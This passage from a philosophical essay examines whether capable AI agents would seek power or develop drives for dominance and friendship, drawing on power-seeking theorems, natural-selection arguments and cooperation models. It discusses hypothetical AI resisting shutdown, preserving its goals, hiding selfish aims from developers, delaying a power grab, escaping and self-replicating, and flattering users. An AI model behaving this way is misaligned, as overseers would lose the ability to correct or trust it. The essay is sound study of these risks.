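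POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

The symbols mean the following:

- *s* is the state the agent is in.
- R is a reward function, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*.
- γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as a reward now, a reward two steps away γ² times as much, and so on. A patient agent has a γ close to 1.
- V\*(*s*) is the largest total of discounted reward that the agent could collect starting from *s*, if it always chose as well as possible.
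- E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by how probable each one is.

Turner and colleagues subtract R(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and has no control over that reward. The fraction at the front, (1 − γ)/γ, converts the total into a reward per step. For example, an agent that could collect one point at every later step would get γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the fraction gives one. POWER is therefore the reward per step that an agent could expect from here on, averaged over the goals it might have.

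Suppose the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely. A state that the agent can never leave, such as being destroyed, then has a POWER of 1/2, because that is the average reward for being there. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its POWER rises to 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. The formula measures how good a position is to be in, without referring to any desire for power or pleasure in having it.

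To see why this might affect what agents do, imagine an agent facing two doors. The left door leads to outcome A and nothing else. The right door leads to a hall, from which the agent can go on to B, C or D. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals draws a utility, meaning a score for how much the agent wants something, at random for each of the four outcomes. Each has the same chance, 1/4, of scoring highest. If the extra step through the hall costs nothing, the agent does best to go left only when A is its favourite, so the right door is best with probability 3/4. (With random numbers between 0 and 1, the hall's POWER is also 3/4, against 1/2 for A. But that 3/4 is the average score of the best outcome in reach, and not a probability.)

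Turner and colleagues do not have to assume that the scores are drawn at random. Any four different scores, say 10, 7, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the 10 behind the right door. When Turner and colleagues write that an action is best for "most" reward functions, they mean that at least as many such rearrangements favour the action as oppose it.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that, in environments with certain symmetries, actions that keep more options open are best for most reward functions. It also proves that agents that maximize long-run average reward will mostly avoid getting stuck in any one state they cannot leave. Being switched off is often such a state, and so is losing at Pac-Man. Under most reward functions for that game, walking straight into a ghost is a mistake, although hardly any of these functions resemble the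 game's real score.

But seeking more POWER is not always best for an agent. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can go straight to a place that offers two final outcomes, or to a place from which it can reach those two and a third outcome. The second place has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but the agent takes longer to reach the first two outcomes through it. Going there is best only if the agent likes the third outcome most, which happens one time in three.

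The theorems concern agents that choose perfectly in a finite world, and Turner and colleagues say the theorems do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the assumption of perfect choice and showed that similar results hold for any decision-maker that is "retargetable", roughly meaning that changing its settings would make it pursue different outcomes. Turner has since written on his website, TurnTrout, that he considers the focus on optimal behaviour misleading for thinking about AI alignment, and that the later paper is more likely to apply to realistic agents.

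### Having power and pursuing it

In his definition of instrumental convergence, Bostrom reasons that certain things would increase an agent's chances of reaching its goal, so many agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that the second claim does not follow from the first. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he does not value the money more than the time it would take, and he would probably fail. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on what the agent would have to give up, the risks and the alternatives.

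In the two-door example, if going through the right door lowers the agent's score by a quarter of the gap between the worst and best possible scores, and utilities are spread evenly over that range, the probability that the right door is best falls from 3/4 to almost exactly 1/2. The hall is just as useful once the agent is there, but an observer can no longer predict that the agent will go there.

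Some people have told Gallow that a superintelligence could gain power with few drawbacks. He replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so the claim assumes something about the superintelligence's desires. His reply seems only partly right. What counts as a drawback does depend on an agent's desires, but a more capable agent also fails less often, which is an advantage whatever it wants.

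Gallow then tests the second claim. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. Each way the world could turn out has a score for how well it would satisfy her. He assumes that every outcome has the same expected score, that high scores are as likely as correspondingly low ones, and that knowing one score doesn't help predict the others. If Sia is instrumentally rational, she picks the option with the highest expected utility, the probability-weighted score that Yudkowsky and Soares used for their mind with 200 strange wants.

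His first result is that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two one-off options, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is dancing. But when there are more than two options, or when one choice leads to others, he finds three biases.

The first is towards options that leave less to chance. A gamble over many outcomes averages good scores with bad ones, so its expected utility tends to be middling, while a near-certain outcome can have an extreme one. Options with extreme scores are more likely to rank either best or worst. In one illustration with three options, Sia's chances of choosing them are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. Gallow doubts that this favours anything on Bostrom's list. Self-improvement, for example, may well leave more to chance, because nobody can be sure what a mind will do after making itself cleverer.

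A second bias is towards Sia keeping her present desires. Suppose that she can either keep them and choose between *a* and *b*, or accept new ones that will make her choose *a*. Keeping them lets her get whichever outcome she now prefers. She may also care about the change itself, so she can give *a* with old desires and *a* with new ones different scores. If all three scores are drawn from the same probability distribution, keeping her desires is best two times in three, by the same arithmetic as with the doors.

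The remaining bias is towards choices that leave more choices for later. If Sia can take today's prize or wait, and the prize changes every day, she will probably wait, because only one plan involves taking the first prize and many involve waiting. This agrees with Turner and colleagues, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias towards survival or power. In his example, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. Other things being equal, the bias makes her more likely to pull the trigger, because doing so can lead to more choices.

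Gallow warns that even where a bias exists, the outcome it makes more likely may still be unlikely. For example, someone asked to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

Gallow also lets Sia care about how an outcome comes about, whereas in the example of the doors only the final outcome matters. An agent whose aim is to calculate digits of π, for instance, might prefer not to take time away from its calculations to gather resources. But Gallow's even odds come from complete ignorance about what Sia wants, so they do not show whether agents with the kinds of goals people actually give to machines would want resources or be indifferent to them.

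### What counting goals cannot show

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims. The first is that certain things would help a wide range of agents reach their goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. The third is that they would pursue them far enough to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad would find money useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people.

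He mainly criticizes the last claim, which matters most for AI risk. Whether capable agents would want power at all depends on the middle claim, so some of his criticism isn't relevant here. For instance, he objects that Turner and colleagues argue mainly that an agent would resist being switched off, when they need to show that it would try to disempower humanity. But an agent that resisted being switched off would be seeking power in their sense even if it left humanity alone.

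Two of his other objections do bear on the middle claim. He asks what would happen if designers replaced the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent could move between freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Accepting this would give us an easy way to make AI systems harmless. One could instead reply that a sensible agent would regard all the states in Dreamland as much the same and would not be attracted by their number, but then it is hard to see why the number of states should have mattered before.

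The two-door example has the same problem. If we divide outcome A into ten versions that differ only in the colour of the wallpaper, and score each separately, the left door leads to ten outcomes and the right door to three, so the left door is best with probability 10/13. Only the description of the building has changed. The result of 3/4 holds only if the four outcomes are the ones the agent distinguishes and cares about.

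Thorstad also objects that counting rearranged goals is a poor guide to how any particular agent will behave. He supposes that he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and that he values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Three-quarters of the possible ways to assign those four values to the options make a crime the best choice, as with the doors. This doesn't mean he was lucky to turn out law-abiding, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random, and training doesn't assign an AI's goals at random either.

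This is a strong objection to using the theorems as forecasts, and it is related to the earlier point that the number of possible minds does not determine how likely each kind is. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate it. They say that one should go by the count in the absence of prior information, but that we have some, because designers usually try to specify a good goal. They add that it may be hard to specify one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. Neither the theorems nor Thorstad's example can show how hard this is in practice.

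### A defence of part of the claim

Tarsney thinks the critics have shown a gap in the argument, but that the claim is still partly right. Like Gallow, he imagines an agent that maximises expected utility and has random goals, but he assumes less about where the goals come from. He assumes that any assignment of scores to outcomes is as likely as the same scores rearranged among the outcomes, that no kind of assignment is ruled out in advance, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

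He measures power by the "lotteries" an agent can choose from, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose one position offers every lottery that another offers, and some more. An agent in the first position can do whatever it would have done in the second, so it never does worse there, and for some goals it does better. An agent that chooses between the two positions, and tosses a coin when they are equally good, is therefore more likely than not to choose the first.

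A stronger result holds when the larger set of lotteries surrounds the smaller one. Whatever the agent wants, it can then shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, so it will choose the more powerful position with probability 1 and will even take some risk to reach it. Tarsney suggests that extra money, energy or computing power can come close to meeting this condition. Survival usually fits too, with a little idealisation, because a living agent could do nothing and so bring about whatever would happen if it were dead. Free information also fits, because an agent can always ignore it.

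But real choices nearly always involve giving something up, so neither position offers every option the other does. Tarsney proves that, in some of these cases, no measure of power can predict what an agent will do without further information about its goals. With four possible outcomes, his proof compares two positions. In one, the agent can rule out any one outcome and face equal chances of the other three. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

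- An agent that is easy to please gives one outcome a score of 0 and the other three a score of 1. In the first position it can rule out the bad outcome and expect a score of 1. In the second it can expect only 5/6.
- An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a score of 1 and the other three a score of 0. It can expect 1/3 in the first position and 1/2 in the second.

The two agents want different sorts of power, one to prevent the worst outcome and the other to obtain the best. An observer who doesn't know which kind of agent is more common cannot say which position a random agent is more likely to choose. This limits how well one can predict an AI's behaviour from its capability alone.

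The limit matters less when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility can do better, whether it is easy or hard to please, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. The claim predicts much less in a crowded world where even the strongest agent cannot come close to absolute power, and where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet private life. Both Carlsmith's cheque and his billion-dollar company fit this, since people seek power when they can easily get a lot of it and mostly don't bother otherwise.

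Tarsney adds that power in his sense need not come at anyone's expense. If several friends order a pizza together and each would accept any topping another suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. An agent has reason to take power away from others only when they want something different and will not give way. He also considers agents that are averse to seeking power, whatever it would bring them. He thinks that if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to have this aversion than an attraction to seeking power. The aversion would be much more likely if designers managed to train it in.

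### Whether an intellect must have desires at all

All of these arguments assume an agent that wants something. Gallow asks why an intelligent system should want anything. It might play chess, write emails, manage someone's finances and direct air traffic without wanting to do these things or anything else. Most of our technology performs tasks for us but has desires only in a loose, metaphorical sense. Gallow calls this a fair concern and then sets it aside. Tarsney also thinks it is far from obvious that a system with enough cognitive ability must be an agent, but he expects people to build agents anyway, because agents can take over human work.

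Instrumental convergence would not apply to an intelligent mind that wanted nothing, if such a mind is possible, because a means has to be a means to something. The instrumental claim is therefore about capable *agents*, which may be a smaller class than intelligent minds. The argument does not require desires that involve longing or disappointment. It requires only that a system choose its actions by how well they serve some goal, even one a user gave it five minutes ago, and that it be able to recognize that power would help. A chess program chooses moves to win the game, but it does not protect its electricity supply, because its calculations cover only the board.

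### Telling an instrumental desire for power from a final one

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of an AI model in training, treats instrumental convergence as a conditional thesis that capability and goals make power useful under some conditions. The arguments support nothing stronger. A capable agent will pursue power when power serves its goals, it has an opportunity, and the drawbacks are small enough. None of these conditions is part of being intelligent, so instrumental convergence doesn't support the conceptual claim that intelligence requires a desire for power. It also leaves open whether the agent would find dominance rewarding, as people with a strong power motive do.

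The difference would be clearest if power stopped being useful. Suppose somebody gave the sand-counter a complete and reliable count. If it wanted its cameras and computers only for counting, it would have no reason to keep them. A mind that enjoyed controlling things would hold on to them, like the miser with his money, and look for something else to control.

The difference between wanting power as a means and wanting it for its own sake would also show in the kind of power an agent sought. An agent that needs ten more computers has no reason to care whether it builds them, buys them or persuades their owner to hand them over, except that one way may be cheaper or safer. Someone with a strong power motive would prefer to persuade the owner, and would enjoy impressing or advising people even when nothing further came of it. An agent that wanted power only as a means would do these things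 only when they helped it reach its goals, and would not bother to humiliate a rival it had already beaten.

In other circumstances, an agent that wants power only as a means would look like one that wants it for its own sake. An agent that wants as many digits of π as possible can always use another computer, so an observer never sees whether it would lose interest in computers once they stopped being useful. The same is true of an agent that counts grains of sand and wants to be ever more certain of its count. Both kinds of agent will take near-absolute power if they can get it with little effort or risk. And if grabbing power too early would get an agent switched off, both have reason to wait, so an agent's modest behaviour while it is weak does not reveal which kind it is, or whether it wants power at all.

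An instrumental desire might also turn into a final one, as when a miser who presumably first wanted money to pay bills comes to want money for its own sake. Carlsmith mentions that a system could come to want power in the same way, because power went along with good performance during training.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the danger comes from what an AI does to secure resources, whatever its motive. They are right about an agent that has an open-ended goal and can easily gain resources. If the agent's goal is limited, the motive matters in practice, because people can stop it from seeking power as a means by giving it what it wanted the power for.

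## Whether competition would produce drives for dominance and for friendship

Pinker, Zador and LeCun find it reassuring that AI systems did not evolve. But people copy the systems that do well and drop the ones that do badly, which looks much like natural selection. If competition gave our ancestors desires for power and company, competition among AI systems might produce the same desires in them.

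A drive that arose in this way would differ from a desire for power as a means. The coffee robot works out that it should avoid trucks, whereas a male lion kills another male's cubs without working out that this helps him reproduce. Lionesses are more ready to mate when they have no young cubs, so males that killed cubs left more offspring, and the tendency spread.

If selection among many agents reliably produces drives for dominance and friendship, these drives are not accidents of one species. They would still not be part of intelligence itself, because competition would cause them, and organisms with no intelligence also compete. But anyone who made large numbers of AI systems compete would have reason to expect the drives to develop.

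### Hendrycks's argument that selection favours selfish AI

The best-known argument of this kind is about dominance. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, begins with three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated, and argues that AI systems will meet them all:

- Variation: individuals differ. Companies, armies and private users adapt AI systems to different purposes.
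- Retention: later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers modify existing systems, or reuse their designs and training data.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread more than others. Users take up some systems in large numbers and abandon the rest.

The conditions don't require genes, so they can apply to software. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Chrome spread, Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft built its replacement on Chrome's underlying technology.

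A small advantage can make a rare variant the majority over many generations. If one AI system in a hundred belongs to a variant that leaves 10 per cent more successors per generation than the others, that variant will outnumber all the others combined after 49 generations. That many human generations would take roughly a thousand years or more, but Hendrycks thinks AI systems could pass through several generations in minutes.

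Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, because selfish variants would have a competitive advantage. An AI told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will sometimes make more money for its owner. A company is less likely to switch off an AI that its daily operations depend on. An AI that gains influence and resources will be better at the tasks its owner sets, so owners will want more like it. Firms that refuse to let such systems make decisions will lose business to firms that allow it.

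He calls a system "selfish" if it behaves in ways that spread its own information, often at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. An AI that takes over a task and leaves people jobless can be selfish in this sense without knowing what a person is. One of his examples from nature is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both. Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research makes a similar point about the rabies virus, which evolved to manipulate mammals far cleverer than itself.

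These examples support the claim that selection produces selfish behaviour, but they also show that such behaviour has little to do with wanting power. The fluke controls the ant but takes no satisfaction in it. Hendrycks says in an appendix that selfishness, as he defines it, need not involve seeking power or even preserving oneself. An agent may spread its information better by giving up resources to its offspring or by dying to save its relatives. Selection can also make animals less powerful, as when elephants become smaller and weaker where there are no predators.

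### AI development as domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions, but they think the conditions are too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", in which evolving populations can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. These include how faithfully offspring copy their parents, how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck, and how smoothly fitness changes as traits change.

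AI development is far from a typical case of natural selection. Companies borrow ideas from their rivals, so lines of descent mix, and engineers sometimes replace a whole design at once, whereas evolution mostly makes small changes. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that engineers have some idea of what a change will do and choose which systems to keep.

Boudry and Friederich compare the selection of AI systems to the domestication of animals. They call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs, partly by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. Such breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, yet produces the opposite of what Hendrycks predicts. Boudry and Friederich accuse him of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses the broad one,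 which covers dog breeding, to show that AI systems will undergo selection, and then draws a conclusion that follows only if nobody is choosing which systems get reproduced.

A domesticated animal or AI system can still be dangerous. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and Boudry and Friederich say that an army could breed lethal AI systems while keeping full control of their reproduction. On their account, the danger depends on what the breeders want.

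Hendrycks argues in his appendix that the distinction between artificial and natural selection makes little difference, because breeders who have to compete can't freely choose which traits to select, and a developer who selects against selfishness may lose to one who doesn't. This is a fair point about developers, but competition between owners differs from competition between the things they own. Competition between shepherds, for example, produces dogs that are better at obeying shepherds. For Hendrycks's conclusion to follow, selfish AI systems would have to be more useful to their owners than obedient ones. That may be true where an owner profits from cheating other people, but it is less likely where the owner would be the victim.

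Boudry and Friederich also point to aviation, which became safer under fierce competition because passengers and regulators demanded safety. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, for example, contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They allow that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many uses and its makers do not fully understand how it works. Traditional breeders did not understand heredity either, and their crops were occasionally poisonous, but their selection was still not blind in the way that favours selfishness.

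A clever AI might notice what its developers were selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this is close to circular, because the AI would already need to be selfish to want to hide it. This is a good objection to Hendrycks, who is trying to explain where selfishness comes from. But deception remains a concern, because an AI with any goal its developers disliked, even an unselfish one such as counting sand more accurately, would have an instrumental reason to hide it.

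### What would happen if AI systems bred themselves

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls. They think even breeding is riskier than it looks. Farmers selected animals for traits such as milk and fur, which didn't affect whether farmers could control them, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, which may help a system escape control.

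Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that programmers have selected chess computers for greater ability for decades, and the computers have not become harder to control. The example shows that one kind of ability can grow without a drive to dominate. It is less reassuring about general intelligence, because a chess program calculates only what happens on the board and could not plan an escape. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues add that programmers who select a complicated AI can judge it only by its behaviour, so they may miss a rare and disastrous failure. They do not claim that such selection would give the AI a desire for power.

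In Tierra, an experiment in digital evolution, small programs copied themselves inside a computer and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved, followed by parasites of the parasites. Both sides agree that if AI systems escaped and copied themselves without supervision, imperfect attempts to get rid of them would select for those best at evading control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry doubts that this would end the world, because defenders would adapt too, and he thinks it is some way off. Müller and colleagues think it may be close, and cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do it.

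A population of escaped AI systems would probably acquire drives to survive and spread, but not necessarily anything like the human power motive. Resistant bacteria, for example, are very hard to get rid of but have no desire for status. High rank benefited our ancestors because they lived in groups and recognised one another. Escaped AI systems would need to live in something like a society before selection could favour a desire for high rank.

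### What human users would select for

For now, people select among AI systems, and many people want to be liked. Hendrycks expects users to grow fond of AI systems that are charming or funny, or that imitate dead relatives, and to be outraged at any proposal to switch them off. A system that says "please don't turn me off!" may survive longer whether or not it minds being turned off. Hendrycks counts all such behaviour as selfish. He adds that training AI systems on human approval may reward flattery, since people tend to approve of hearing what they already believe.

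Selection of this kind can also begin outside the laboratory. Boudry quotes Müller and colleagues, who say that developers may select for docility while the platforms that offer AI systems to the public select for engagement. Boudry agrees that this could do harm, as cigarettes do, but attributes the harm to people who want to make money. He and Friederich mock the idea that cocker spaniels' genes manipulate us through floppy ears, since breeders' preference for floppy ears fully explains the trait.

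Selection by users favours the appearance of warmth. Someone choosing a companion app can judge how it talks, how well it remembers her troubles and whether it seems pleased to hear from her. If two apps behave identically but only one is disposed to seek her company, she has no reason to choose that one. Its maker has no reason to favour it either, because customers pay the same for both. In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), Boudry says that an AI professing undying love shows only the appearance of romantic feelings.

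Dog breeders could not see into dogs' minds either, though, and selected animals that behaved as if they liked people. The resulting dogs seek out human company without being asked and become distressed when left alone. It seems that real fondness for people was the easiest way to produce the behavior breeders wanted. However, dogs descend from wolves, which already formed bonds with one another, so breeders had an affiliation motive to work with.

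A companion app might come to meet part of the definition of a drive without any such evolutionary history. If users stay longer with apps that contact them first, developers will favour systems that seek contact unprompted. But a timer that sends "I was thinking about you" at eight every evening would keep users just as well without wanting company, so seeking contact isn't enough to show that an app desires it.

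### Friendship as a solution to the problem of cooperation

Competition can also favour cooperation, since a group that works together will often beat individuals who don't. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in a talk in San Diego in December 2025 that many human values arose this way. Animals that had friends got help when they were in trouble. Anger made them punish cheats, and envy made them resist anyone becoming too powerful. Many mammals show versions of these emotions, and cooperation has evolved independently many times. Millidge therefore thinks that many competing AI systems might develop similar values.

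The prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of cooperation, shows why this might happen. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect, which means to cheat. A player's score depends on both choices:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

You score more by defecting, whatever the other player does. The same is true for the other player, so you both defect and get 1 each, although you could have had 3 each by cooperating.

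The result can change if the players may meet again. Let δ (delta) be the probability, after each round, that there will be another. Suppose that your partner cooperates until you defect, and then defects for ever. If you always cooperate, you can expect

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

If you defect now, you get 5 once and 1 in every later round, so you can expect

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the chance of meeting again. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If δ is 0.8, for example, cooperating is worth 15 and defecting 9. If δ is 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4.

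Under permanent retaliation, one mistake ruins the relationship. Millidge prefers a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move. He describes it as starting without cooperating, but the usual version starts by cooperating. Two players who both began by defecting and then strictly copied each other would never cooperate. Milder punishment is a weaker deterrent. A player who cheats someone playing ordinary tit-for-tat can restore cooperation by accepting a score of 0 in the next round, so cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of meeting again is at least 2/3.

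The calculation shows that cooperation can last once it exists, but not that it will arise. If both players always defect, neither can do better by being the only one to change strategy, however likely they are to meet again.

### When the conditions for cooperation fail

Millidge says that cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions, and most of them correspond to something in the game:

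- The agents must have roughly equal power. Suppose you are strong enough to get 2.5 per round, and not 1, when your partner retaliates. The required chance of meeting again rises from 0.5 to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.5) = 0.8. If you can get 3, you have no reason to cooperate at all.
- There must be something to gain from cooperating. Agents with exactly opposite goals cannot both do better.
- Agents must remember one another, or know one another's reputations, because nobody can retaliate against a cheat they do not recognise.
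- Cheating must be possible. Otherwise anger at cheats has no use.
- Agents must be able to communicate well enough to make and keep agreements.
- They must have limited computing power, so that they cannot calculate the best moment to betray a partner.

Millidge admits that AI systems may not meet these conditions. One may become much more powerful than any other, though he points out that weaker agents can band together and may be stronger combined. AI systems might read each other's internal states, which would make lying very difficult. Two systems might merge instead of trading. A system that cared only about paperclips and one that cared only about staplers would have less to exchange than two people who each have many interests.

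An AI that needs help can also copy itself, whereas an early human who needed help with a hunt had to find someone else and hope that he would share the meat. The AI would have to make sure that the copies kept the same goal, but it would not have to win them over.

Even if AI systems cooperate, they may leave humans out. Hendrycks says people cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, because ravens have little to offer. He expects that far more capable AI systems might cooperate among themselves and see humans similarly. This matters a great deal for human safety, but it does not count against Millidge's claim that competition produces friendship, because human friendship also began among people who could be useful to each other.

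### Cooperating without liking one's partners

The players in the game don't need to like each other to cooperate. A player who expects 15 from cooperating and 9 from cheating already has enough reason to cooperate. Cooperation without affection is also common in nature. In some chains of bacteria, about one cell in ten kills itself to supply the others with nitrogen, and Hendrycks remarks that neither bacteria nor insects sacrifice themselves out of love.

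Millidge argues that humans have cooperative feelings, as well as cooperative behaviour, because they cannot calculate the consequences every time they act. He thinks rules such as "thou shalt not steal" compress a long calculation about what usually happens to thieves. He accepts that AI systems with enough computing power might just keep calculating when to betray their partners. If they always concluded that it was too early, there would still be something like a civilisation, but its members would not have values in the moral philosopher's sense.

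But limited computing power does not by itself produce friendship either. One commenter on Millidge's talk distinguishes caring about something for its own sake from following a habit that has proved useful. As a child, the commenter habitually asked his parents to drive him places, and he dropped the habit almost as soon as it stopped working. An agent could save computing power by making a habit of cooperating with reliable partners, but it could drop that habit just as easily. The commenter thinks a friend who would do the same once the friendship stopped being useful was never really a friend.

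In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that our ancestors evolved to care about their friends, and not just to act as if they did, because the human genome is so small. Its roughly 3 billion letters hold about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, which is too little for a complete guide to when lying is safe. Our ancestors also had to look honest before they were clever enough to judge this for themselves. Making people really care about their friends was a simple way for genes to make them look like good friends.

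Developers train AI systems by gradient descent. The computer calculates how a small change to each adjustable number in the system would have affected performance, then changes all the numbers slightly to improve it. This adjusts the system directly, with no genome in between. At two bytes each, the 405 billion numbers in Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024, take up about a thousand times as much space as the human genome. A system of that size can store a huge number of separate patterns for what to say to whom, so it has less need of a single disposition to care. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers should not expect human friendship to emerge even if they trained AI systems in an imitation of a prehistoric tribe.

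This is a good reason to think that selection for friendly behaviour is less likely to produce real friendliness in AI systems than in animals, but it does not show that real friendliness in AI systems is unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that gradient descent somewhat favours simple solutions, and caring about a partner might be simpler than following thousands of rules for pretending to care. Lions also have small genomes, so a small genome is not enough to produce friendliness.

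Anger is a harder case for the calculating agent, because it can be useful when it is unreasonable. People have more reason to avoid provoking someone known to take revenge whatever the consequences than someone who first considers whether revenge is worth the trouble. An AI could get the same protection by committing itself to retaliate and letting others inspect its program. It would then punish cheats as reliably as an angry person would, but without holding a grudge.

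### Niceness, cooperation and the desire to belong

In Carlsmith's account, an agent that cooperated only for its own benefit would lack niceness, which means giving other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake. He discusses a thought experiment in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine himself trapped inside a computer belonging to very slow aliens whose society he disliked. Fridman could perhaps escape by killing them all, but he is nice and would not. To a nice agent, the aliens' desire not to die is a reason not to kill them, even if killing them would be safe and convenient.

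Niceness in this sense differs from cooperation, and the difference becomes clear when power is unequal. Carlsmith notes that much of the practical benefit of niceness comes from letting agents of similar strength live together without fighting. An agent that cooperated only for that benefit would have no reason to keep cooperating once it was strong enough to do without its partners, while a nice agent would still have one.

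Being nice is also different from wanting company. A hermit may be careful never to harm anyone and still be happiest alone. Members of a violent gang may badly want to belong to it but not care about anyone outside it. Carlsmith imagines a sect of people who are kind, law-abiding and cooperative, but whose main desire, to make paperclips with their own money, has nothing to do with other people.

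Concern for others can be just as real if it began because it was useful. Carlsmith writes that "our hearts have, in fact, been shaped by power," and he thinks this helps explain why people now value niceness for its own sake. Competition turned a useful kind of behaviour into a final desire at least once, and it could do so again in artificial minds. But Millidge's conditions explain only why the behaviour would be useful. Selection or training would produce the desire only if caring were also the easiest way to produce the behaviour, as it may have been in humans.

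If competing AI systems all came to cooperate, that would not show that they wanted to belong. The need to belong is a need for lasting bonds with particular people, whereas an agent that cooperates for gain wants whichever partner offers the best terms. It would replace an old partner with a slightly better one without regret, and if it could do everything itself, it would need no partner. Such agents might deal honestly with one another for centuries without becoming attached.

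## The view that intelligence depends on bodily needs and feelings

A long tradition in biology and philosophy holds that thinking grew out of keeping a fragile body alive, and that a mind with nothing to lose could not tell what was worth thinking about. If so, any intelligent being has at least one concern of its own, staying alive, and desires for power or company might follow from that. This tradition denies that a mind could be like the sand-counter or the coffee robot, whose goals someone could change without making them any better or worse at thinking.

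### How things come to matter to a living cell

A stone lasts by doing nothing, but a living cell has to keep rebuilding itself and dies if it stops. In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-production". Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, define an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce components, where the components do two things:

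- They continually regenerate the network that produces them.
- They make the system a distinct unit, separate from its surroundings.

A cell is autopoietic, meaning that it produces and maintains itself. Its chemical reactions produce the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together to go on reacting. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than its own parts.

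The philosopher Hans Jonas reached a similar idea by thinking about metabolism. An organism survives only by constantly replacing its matter with new material from its surroundings, which it may fail to get. Jonas concluded that every organism, however simple, is concerned with staying alive. He called mortality "the narrow door through which value" entered an indifferent universe.

Weber and Varela combine the two ideas and illustrate them with a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Sucrose is food only because the bacterium uses it to keep itself going. Before organisms existed, sugar would not have been good for anything. Followers of this "enactive" approach call what the bacterium does "sense-making".

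But something can be good *for* a thing without mattering *to* it. Oil is good for an engine, but nobody thinks the engine cares. The bacterium differs from the engine because it finds its own sugar and uses it to build itself, but that may show only that it behaves as if it cared. Jonas answered that we know from our own case what it is to strive, and can recognise striving in other creatures because we are alive too. Critics have called this anthropomorphism, and it does resemble how viewers of Heider and Simmel's animation saw fear in a triangle.

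Later writers in the tradition agree that self-production is not enough. Thompson (2011) describes tiny membrane bubbles that produce and repair their own boundary but have no metabolism. They cannot adjust to their surroundings, whereas a bacterium can detect that sugar is getting scarcer and change direction. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo points out that self-production is all-or-nothing, since a cell is either alive or dead. To treat one situation as better than another, an organism must also be able to detect how close it is to dying.

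*Di Paolo on Cognition and Sense-Making* (2010), a post on the blog *The Bounds of Cognition*, objects that a system could be robust and adaptive without anything being positive or negative for it. Barrett also complains that Weber and Varela don't make clear what value is, and that later work doesn't either.

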